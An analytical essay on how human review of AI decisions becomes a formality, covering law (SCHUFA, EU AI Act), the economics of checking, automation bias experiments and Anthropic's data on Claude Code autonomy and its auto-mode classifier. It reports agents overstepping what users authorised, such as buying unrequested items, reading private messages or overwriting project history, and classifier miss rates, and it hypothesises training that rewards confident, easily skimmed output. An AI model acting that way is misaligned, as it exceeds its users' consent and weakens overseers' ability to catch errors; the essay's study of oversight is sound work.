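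The ruling matters for advisory systems because its test is what people do with the advice. If a bank employee always follows the score, signing the refusal does not make the score mere advice. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* likewise interprets the judgment as covering scores that people follow in almost every case, even if those people take part in the decision.

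That reading is persuasive, but the court did not say how often a recipient must follow scores to count as drawing strongly on them, or examine what human review at the bank would be enough. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the result depended on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. Another scoring company might escape Article 22 by showing that its customers often depart from its scores. A court would need records of the customers' decisions to establish that, and an applicant is unlikely to have them.

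### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used to assess creditworthiness or sort job applicants. Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of the listed fields if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system has to be intended for at least one of four kinds of work:

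- a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured documents into structured data
- improving something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a draft
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment
- a task that prepares for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files

The provider judges whether its own system qualifies for the exemption, and must document its reasons and register the system. A system that profiles people never qualifies, so a company like SCHUFA cannot escape the rules by calling its score preparatory. This makes the exemption considerably narrower than "advice". Software that translates job applications may be exempt, but software that ranks the applicants will normally be high-risk even if a manager makes every hiring decision.

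Article 14 also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies recommendations for human decisions. The article does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

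These provisions were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws a year later. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. On that timetable neither the exemption nor the oversight duty applies yet, so there is no record of how companies behave under them.

### How the rules can reward a signature

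All of these rules make it easier to sell or use a system that leaves the decision to a person. They differ in how closely they examine whether that person decides anything:

| Rule | What a provider gains by staying advisory | What the rule examines |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for clinical advice | No regulation as a medical device | Whether the software enables a clinician to review its basis |
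| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Freedom from the prohibition on automated decisions | How strongly the recipient relies on the output |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Freedom from most high-risk duties | What task the provider intends the system to do |

The American rule depends on what the software is intended to make possible. The exempt chemotherapy tool therefore has the same legal status whether an oncologist reads the best-matching studies before choosing a drug or takes the top item on the list within seconds. In the National Law Review, a lawyer advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to invest in labelling and in interfaces that support independent judgement. This is good advice and probably produces better software, but a developer can follow it fully without finding out whether anyone opens the studies.

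Under SCHUFA, a signature alone gives a lender less protection, because a court can examine how the decision was actually made. The lender could respond by giving its staff the time and information to disagree with the score. A cheaper response would be to have them overrule a few low scores and keep a record of it. Both would lower the rate at which the lender follows the score, so a court would need to know why staff departed from it as well as how often.

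A physician's signature on a prescription renewal can be valuable for liability reasons even when little judgement went into it, because a physician is a familiar person to hold responsible. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told the Associated Press that he envisions AI taking over enough routine work for each doctor to manage thousands more patients. A doctor who had to approve 480 renewals in an eight-hour day would have one minute for each, and the law could still count every approval as a physician's decision.

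## What it costs to keep a person in the decision

A doctor who approves a prescription renewal spends time on it, and the patient has to wait. Anyone who deploys AI has to weigh burdens like these against the mistakes a reviewer would catch. The calculations below use invented figures to show which quantities matter and how the comparison changes as AI improves.

### The speed limit set by review

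Suppose a task takes 60 minutes, including 10 minutes of human review. If an AI system cuts the other 50 minutes to 5, the task takes 15 minutes, a fourfold speedup. Without the review, it would take 5 minutes, a twelvefold speedup.

| Time for the AI's part | Total with review | Gain with review | Gain without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 times | 12 times |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 5.5 times | 60 times |
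| Almost nothing | 10 minutes | Just under 6 times | No fixed limit |

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a task becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Here p is 5/6 and s is 10, so the whole task becomes 4 times faster. However large s becomes, the speedup stays below 1 / (1 − p), which is 6 here.

The review takes ten minutes with or without the AI, but it becomes a larger share of the job as the AI shortens the rest. Dropping the review would have saved a sixth of the total time before the AI was introduced, and it saves two-thirds once the AI needs only five minutes for its part. The temptation to remove the reviewer therefore grows even if reviewing becomes no more tedious.

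The sixfold limit applies to how long one task takes. A firm can still complete more tasks by hiring more reviewers, each of whom could check 48 tasks in an eight-hour day. But it has to pay them, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not expand just because a group of agents can produce more code.

### When a check pays for itself

Let q be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, L the loss from each error that gets through, and r the cost of reviewing one output. Review pays when

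q × d × L > r.

Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer catches half of its errors, and each review costs $2. Review then prevents an average of one error per 100 cases, so it is worth paying for only if an error costs more than $200. It saves an average of $1 per case if an error costs $100, and $100 per case if an error costs $10,000. ChatGPT's default settings roughly follow this logic, letting it make low-risk changes without asking but requiring confirmation before it completes a payment.

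A firm can also review only some cases. Suppose 1,000 cases contain 20 errors that cost $100 each, and a screening program flags 100 cases containing 12 of those errors. If each review costs $2 and reviewers catch half the errors, reviewing the flagged cases costs $200 and saves $600. Reviewing the other 900 would cost $1,800 and save only $400. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends a similar division, partly because very frequent approval requests can make reviews worse.

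The simple rule leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly overturns a share f of the correct outputs, at a loss of M each time, review pays only when

q × d × L > r + (1 − q) × f × M.

Even a small f can matter a great deal, because most outputs are correct. In the same 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches half the 20 errors and overturns 1% of the 980 correct outputs fixes 10 outputs and spoils about 10. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the firm has paid $2,000 for almost no improvement. If the AI's error rate then drops to 0.2%, the same reviewer fixes one error and still spoils about 10 correct outputs.

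Better AI lowers q and may also lower d. If q falls from 2% to 0.5%, the break-even loss in the simple rule rises from $200 to $800. If d also falls from 50% to 20%, it rises to $2,000. The remaining errors may be harder to see, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI weakens the skills that overseers need. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants who checked the record of an agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

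But review can still be worth its cost as AI improves. A firm that trusts its system more may give it larger jobs, which raises L. The firm can also make checking cheaper. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. Cutting r from $2 to $0.50 would lower the original break-even loss from $200 to $50.

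### When somebody else bears the loss

The firm that pays for review may not be the one that suffers from the errors. Suppose each error costs $10,000, but the firm bears only 1% of that, or $100. Over 1,000 cases, review costs $2,000 and prevents ten errors, which saves $100,000 in total but only $1,000 for the firm. Dropping review therefore leaves the firm $1,000 better off and costs everyone else $99,000. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality.

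Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but verifying the result takes human time, which limits how far the cost of checking can fall. A growing range of work is therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and deploying unverified systems for that work becomes "privately rational". They think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because people can check those outputs in seconds.

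This argument is theoretical and probably overstates how fixed the cost of checking is. Programmers can reduce it by running automated tests on code, for example. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both systems have the same blind spots, but this concern applies much less to a test that runs the program.

The same split can occur inside one organisation. An employee who skims a proposed code change saves their own time, while the employer bears most of the loss if the code fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls shallow review the rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for a reviewer who means to be careful. A company can therefore have good reason to pay for careful review and still get little of it.

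### High-frequency trading

In high-frequency trading, firms compete to trade within fractions of a second, so a firm that had a person approve each order could not compete. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of a trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay. Faster software alone could at most double that system's speed.

On 1 August 2012, nobody at the American trading firm Knight Capital stopped such a system in time. Newly installed code had set off a defective function in the firm's order-routing software. According to SEC (2013), the US securities regulator's announcement of its penalty, the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. Orders kept going out while its staff looked for the fault, according to Quimbee's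 case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight's router was ordinary software that never had an advisory role, so it is not an example of an advisory system gaining write access. But the case does suggest where human review is practical in a fast system. The regulator criticised Knight for inadequate procedures for installing and testing code, and for lacking automatic controls, such as one comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It did not object that nobody had approved each order.

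People could have checked the installation without time pressure. A thorough check costing $10,000 would have been worth paying for if it had more than a 1 in 46,000 chance of preventing a $460 million loss. Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems also sent staff 97 emails identifying an error. Nobody acted on them, though Knight had not designed them as alerts.

Externalities explain only part of this case. Finextra reports that the fault disrupted the prices of more than 140 stocks, which affected other traders. But Knight's own loss was so large that investors had to rescue the firm, and the $12 million penalty was small by comparison. Knight therefore had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident. It more likely underestimated the risk, which is easy to do when a disaster has not happened before.

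### Chess with a computer partner

Chess is a cleaner test of whether a human reviewer adds anything, because every game has a clear result. From 2005 to 2008, "freestyle" tournaments let players use any computer help they liked. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams of people and programs did better than both the best humans and the best programs playing alone.

The advantage may have been narrower than this suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to compare 850 performances from those tournaments with a similar number by computers playing alone. The mixed teams had 85 of the 100 best scores for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

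According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human partner in centaur chess mostly chose which program to follow when several disagreed. The human often did not judge the moves at all. For years afterwards, programs were so strong that this no longer helped. Programs now differ enough in how they work for the choice to matter again, but another program makes it. Similarly, in Shoresh's simulations, which paired a strong chess program with an imitation of a human player, a network trained without chess expertise outdid an expert at recognising which partner had the advantage.

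Some strong players still think they contribute. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use computers. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he says he directed the long-term manoeuvres in his recent games and had the computer check them. But a contributor to *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, counted 126 draws and no wins so far in the next championship. A qualifying event had 136 draws and one win, which followed a blunder that was not among the computer's top five suggestions. This evidence comes only from a forum post, but the player who lost that game seems to have overruled good advice.

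*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out that a person may play better with a computer than without one, yet the pair may be no better than the computer alone. A firm deciding whether to drop its reviewer needs to know whether the reviewer improves on the AI alone, but studies showing that AI helps doctors or programmers usually compare only people with and without AI. The review also argues that people's contribution can move to a different part of the task instead of disappearing. Firms, though, rarely have anything like tournament results to show when their reviewers have started to do more harm than good.

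### What practitioners do

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. The main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems already in production or pilot use. In a widely quoted result, 68% of the 60 systems with an answer to the relevant question (about 41 systems) run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. This includes the 47% that run fewer than five.

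The builders mainly blame unreliability. When they ranked their challenges, 38% put core technical performance (which includes reliability) first, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. Many teams gave up some capability to keep control. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 16 used workflows that fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team kept its agent read-only, so it could write bug reports for engineers but not change the live system. At least two teams had a model score its confidence in each answer, then sent experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest, much like the selective review described above.

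Speed mattered less than the trading example would suggest. Of the deployed systems, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. Interviewees said that agents taking minutes were still ten times faster than people. If an insurance request would otherwise wait until tomorrow, a ten-minute check by a clinician takes up the clinician's time but hardly delays anyone.

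The survey does not show how many of these systems are advisory. A step might be a web search or a payment, so an agent that stops after four steps may already have changed something. The survey is therefore compatible with Stein's finding that action tools make up a growing share of tool use. Pan and colleagues also recruited many respondents through Berkeley events and their own professional networks. The answers are more than a year old, which is a long time at the current rate of progress.

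Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle. That is possible, but the reasons their respondents gave for involving people are at least partly evidence against it. A team that keeps a person involved because its agent makes too many mistakes has less reason to do so once the agent improves. A second survey of the same systems would be better evidence than either argument.

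### Competition and convenience

Competition can push a firm to drop human review when rivals that have done so are faster or cheaper and customers cannot easily see the extra errors. A firm may want to keep its reviewers but be unable to afford them. The US market access rule, under which the SEC penalised Knight Capital, eases this pressure by requiring risk controls of brokers generally, so a careful broker is not at a disadvantage for having them.

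Convenience can lead people to hand decisions to an AI even when they face no competition. Google's operators found it laborious to carry out cooling advice, although no other company was competing to cool the same building. Someone who chooses "Always allow" in ChatGPT is just tired of being asked. Regulating competitors would do little in either case, but making the advice easier to check or carry out might help a lot.

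Cost and convenience seem to explain more of the deployments in Pan's survey than competition does. About 80% of respondents wanted higher productivity and 72% wanted to reduce the hours people spend on tasks, and a firm would want both even without competitors. But firms may care more about productivity when their rivals are becoming more productive, so the two pressures are hard to separate.

### What pushes back

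Unreliability keeps people involved mainly by raising q, while liability can do so by changing who bears the loss. In the earlier example, the firm bore 1% of a $10,000 loss, and review would become worthwhile for it once its share rose above 2%. The law could achieve this without making the firm pay for the whole loss, but it would have to apply often enough for the firm to expect to pay.

Catalini and colleagues expect companies to compete to insure the results of AI agents. An insurer that charges less when a person checks the decisions gives the firm a reason to keep checking, but one that charges the same premium either way removes much of the firm's remaining reason to pay for a reviewer. Reputation is also a limited incentive, because customers can punish a firm only for failures they notice and can trace to it.

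Some companies have brought people back into decisions, and Amazon is the clearest documented case of added review. After a December 2025 outage in one of its cloud services, Amazon required peer review for access to live systems. The Financial Times had blamed an AI tool for the outage, but Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action.

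A second dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon promised in internal documents to add "controlled friction" to changes to the most critical parts of the site. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, covers press reports that senior engineers had to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies requiring this. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "reset" in which changes to 335 critical systems needed two reviews.

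Amazon says only one of these incidents involved AI, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, the AI was acting as an adviser, and the error still reached the website even though a person had to act on the advice first.

Ford brought back human expertise to improve quality and save money. Its chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, told reporters that the company had relied increasingly on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted, according to Transport Topics. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that over three years the company hired 350 veteran engineers, who now run mandatory weekly design reviews and reprogram AI tools that were not working well. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. If each engineer costs $200,000 a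 year, which is only a guess, cutting recall costs by about 1.5% would cover the expense.

Ford says recall and warranty costs are already falling. In June 2026, JD Power's *Porsche Ranks Highest Overall in Initial Quality* (2026) ranked Ford first among mass-market brands. The ranking covers only the first 90 days of ownership, and quality improved across the industry that year, so it is hard to tell how much the engineers contributed. Ford also kept its AI inspection system, which runs in 33 plants. When the system finds a fault, it alerts a worker, who corrects it, so this part of Ford's automation is still advisory.

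Reversals in customer service are weaker evidence about human review, because the companies mostly brought people back to do the work themselves. Fortune (2025) reports that the payments company Klarna resumed hiring human agents after its chief executive concluded that too much focus on cost had led to "lower quality". Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot, but calls increased and team leaders had to answer phones. CERIAS (2026), a security research centre at Purdue University, reports that the bank restored the jobs and apologised after a union took it to a tribunal. Cost alone might not have led the bank to reverse its decision so quickly, or at all.

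At IBM, an AI system handled about 94% of routine personnel requests but could not resolve the rest, some of which involved ethical judgement, according to Quartz (2026). IBM now plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. CERIAS attributes this partly to a realisation that automating routine work had removed the jobs in which junior staff learn to become senior. The break-even rule does not account for this loss of training. A company can save $2 a case today by leaving routine cases to AI, and find ten years later that few of its staff know enough to review the difficult ones.

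## How approval becomes a formality

People who have seen a system get things right many times tend to check it less, so the share of errors a reviewer catches can change with experience. The break-even rule for review treats that share as fixed. Less checking can make approval nominal, as may have happened with the lenders in the SCHUFA case. It can also lead to a formal change, when someone tires of approving each action and gives the system standing permission.

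### From checking to standing permission

Suppose the shop's assistant can now issue refunds, but a clerk must approve each one. At first the clerk opens the customer's account every time and finds that the assistant is right.

Each correct refund is a good reason to check the next one less. By Laplace's rule of succession, a reviewer who starts out knowing nothing about a system's error rate and sees n correct outputs in a row should put the chance that the next one is wrong at 1/(n + 2), which is 10% after eight refunds and 1% after 98. If a check costs $2 and catches half the errors, it is worth making after eight refunds when a mistake would cost more than $40. After 98, a mistake would have to cost more than $400 to justify the check.

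Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One said they checked the system's work at first, then left it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job. Others said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little depended on the result.

The clerk's evidence that the assistant is reliable comes from the clerk's own checks. If the assistant is wrong 2% of the time and the clerk notices half of its errors, the clerk has a 60% chance of noticing no errors in 50 refunds. A clerk who stops opening accounts will notice even fewer, and the longer run of apparent successes will seem to justify having stopped. A visible failure can lead people to check again, as it did for one interviewee after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

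Checking usually gets shallower before it stops. Several interviewees who used coding agents checked only whether the finished program worked, and one pointed out that a long exchange with an agent can be little more than "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever failed. The clerk might still glance at the amount of each refund long after they stopped checking the account history.

People can come to treat approval prompts as a nuisance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, about a third said they had become less careful with them over time, and 21% approved them by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

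The next step is to choose "always allow". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with AI agents, and in 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt contained too little information, for example by showing a command that runs a script but not what the script would do. We can't tell from these reports how risky blanket approval is, because nobody counted the people who used it without incident.

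Granting standing permission is a bigger change than approving prompts carelessly, because choosing "always allow" removes the prompts that a user might later start reading again. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and should not count as a stable preference. Software that offers a standing rule after a run of approvals may therefore present the choice when users are least inclined to think about it.

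A purely advisory system has some protection against approval becoming a formality, because following its advice takes work. With an approval prompt, agreeing takes one click and only objecting takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

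### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can mislead even experts whose own judgement would have been right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

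| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got most of these mammograms wrong. The suggestions were staged, and a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably not stay in use for long. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the bias exists than of how much harm it does in clinics.

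Language models produce a similar effect, along with real benefits. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions first alone and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 65% of the time. Citations made a large difference:

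| | Without a supporting citation | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted the model's correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted the model's wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

Citations made the physicians more willing to follow the model whether or not it was right. This complicates the FDA's approach to clinical advice, which exempts software partly because it shows clinicians the basis of each recommendation. Some physicians may have read the source and found that it seemed to support the wrong answer, while others may have taken its presence as a sign that they didn't need to read it.

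People can also check an AI's work and still miss what is wrong with it. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Visible failures prompted people to look harder, and better agents will presumably produce fewer of them.

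In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested approval prompts on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's requests, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each decision. They allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreach, so they were clearly telling the two apart, though not very well.

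Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the overreach. This group saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, so fewer prompts did not make people stricter. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. The session took about 11 minutes, which is too short for habits that take months to form.

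### Does relying on AI wear down skill?

A reviewer who has lost the skill to do a task may be unable to judge whether it was done well, even when paying full attention. One of Dissanayake's interviewees said that generating everything with AI was making their coding skills rusty. The best measurements of this skill loss come from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel.

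*Augmentation or erosion?* covers a Polish study of doctors who had begun using such a system and then worked without it. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the AI arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

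| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, adjusting for differences between patients. But the trial was too small to settle the question. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, although the studies counted different kinds of growth.

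All these doctors kept handling the instrument and looking for growths themselves. Someone who hands whole tasks to an agent gets much less practice, so their skill might fade faster, though neither study tested this.

### Anthropic's study of autonomy in use

The largest body of evidence on how supervision changes with experience comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and from its public API, which customers use to build their own products on Claude. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could see only individual tool calls in the API.

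Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn on full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (the work between a user message and the next stop), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

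The longest turns also grew. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models were only part of the cause. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

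Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Claude found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Overall, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

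The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, the "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but some calls labeled as having human involvement had none. At least a quarter of the calls therefore seem to have run without anyone involved. Anthropic could not see any review that customers carried out later, outside the calls. About 8,000 of the million calls (0.8%) were actions that nobody could undo.

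### Has supervision changed form or declined?

In Anthropic's interpretation, users change how they supervise Claude as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people need to be in a position to intervene, and Anthropic argues that rules requiring them to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

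The rival interpretation is that supervision declines, and the extra interruptions are too few or too late to replace the approvals people have stopped giving. A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that each user message sets off about ten actions on average. So over 100 turns, Claude takes roughly 1,000 actions and an experienced user interrupts about nine times.

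Many of those interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some because they already had all the help they needed. None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop something dangerous, although some of the corrections may have been for that purpose.

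*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, supports the rival view more directly. It found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. These developers checked the agent's code but not necessarily what else it did while writing it, such as reading a file of passwords, which leaves no trace in the finished code.

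Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that people who gave agents more freedom compensated in other ways, and found none. In 48 of 77 comparisons, giving an agent more freedom was associated with more approval of its requests without close review. More freedom was not associated with the use of safeguards in any of 110 comparisons. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve requests without close review than those who did not (70% versus 43%). The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits at one point in time, so it cannot show that anyone's habits got worse.

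Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions gives the company's interpretation some support. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each message from users who seemed expert in the task led to 12 actions, against five for novices, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often. The people who delegate most are therefore often those best able to direct the work. But even under the study's strictest measure, evidence such as passing tests could count as success, and the silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment passed the automatic checks too.

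The two interpretations differ over how many harmful actions users stop in time. Suppose 20 of an agent's actions are harmful and new users stop 12 of them by refusing approval. If experienced users stop 12 by interrupting, supervision has changed form, but if they stop only four, it has declined, even if they interrupt twice as often as before. Anthropic's published figures don't show which has happened, partly because the interruption rate combines sessions with and without automatic approval, so the extra interruptions could come mostly from people who still approve each action by hand.

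Following the same people over time would also help. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published them in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to approve automatically from the start. The most direct test would use a known number of errors, such as planted ones, and record how many each group stops before they take effect.

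On present evidence, both interpretations seem partly right. Experienced users still monitor the direction of the work, but they scrutinize individual actions less. That is reasonable for edits that anyone can reverse, but not for the small share of actions that take effect immediately and cannot be undone, because users can't interrupt those in time.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Claude Code users accept 93% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns that constant prompts lead people to stop paying close attention. The acceptance rate alone does not show how well users review the prompts, since either careful or careless reviewing could produce it.

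Suppose 20 of 1,000 approval prompts are for unsafe actions. A careful reviewer rejects those 20 and another 50 that are safe but unwanted, perhaps because the agent is about to edit the wrong file. That reviewer approves 93% of the prompts. A reviewer who rejects 70 prompts at random also approves 93%, but catches an average of only 1.4 unsafe actions and has a nearly one-in-four chance of catching none.

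The people in Yan's experiment who approved every action individually would fall in between. If they kept approving 94% of legitimate actions and 40% of the others, they would approve 922 of the 980 safe actions and 8 of the 20 unsafe ones. Their overall approval rate would also be 93%, and they would stop 12 unsafe actions. They might well do worse, because more than a third of the actions in the experiment were overreach, and it is harder to stay alert for something that appears once in 50 prompts.

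Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by building auto mode, an optional setting in which software approves actions for the user. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project go through without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether the user has authorised them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude stops and asks the user for input.

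Of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

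Applying those rates to the same 1,000 prompts gives a rough comparison:

| Who approves | Prompts approved | Unsafe actions stopped, of 20 | Other actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 93% | 20 | 50 |
| Reviewer with the rates from Yan's experiment | 93% | 12 | 58 |
| Random reviewer | 93% | 1.4 | 69 |
| Anthropic's classifier | 98% | 17 | 4 |

The classifier has the highest approval rate and still stops more unsafe actions than two of the three human reviewers, so a high approval rate alone does not mean weak protection. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different sets of actions. The classifier would also let through nearly all of the 50 actions that are safe but unwanted.

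Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise switch the prompts off. It calls the change "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. That seems fair. The 93% figure alone would not justify the change, because it does not measure how many unsafe actions people were stopping. Auto mode is also a clear case of autonomy creep, because software makes decisions that the default settings leave to a person, and the person hears only about the exceptions.

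### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem goes deeper than tiresome prompts. Agents make mistakes that neither advance testing nor checking the final output will reliably catch, so somebody has to follow the work as it happens. Doing this well takes sustained attention, knowledge of the task and an understanding of what the agent is doing. But working with agents gives people less practice at all of these, and so, in the paper's phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described it as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

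They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on signals such as whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could lead models to produce more of it, making careful review even harder. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

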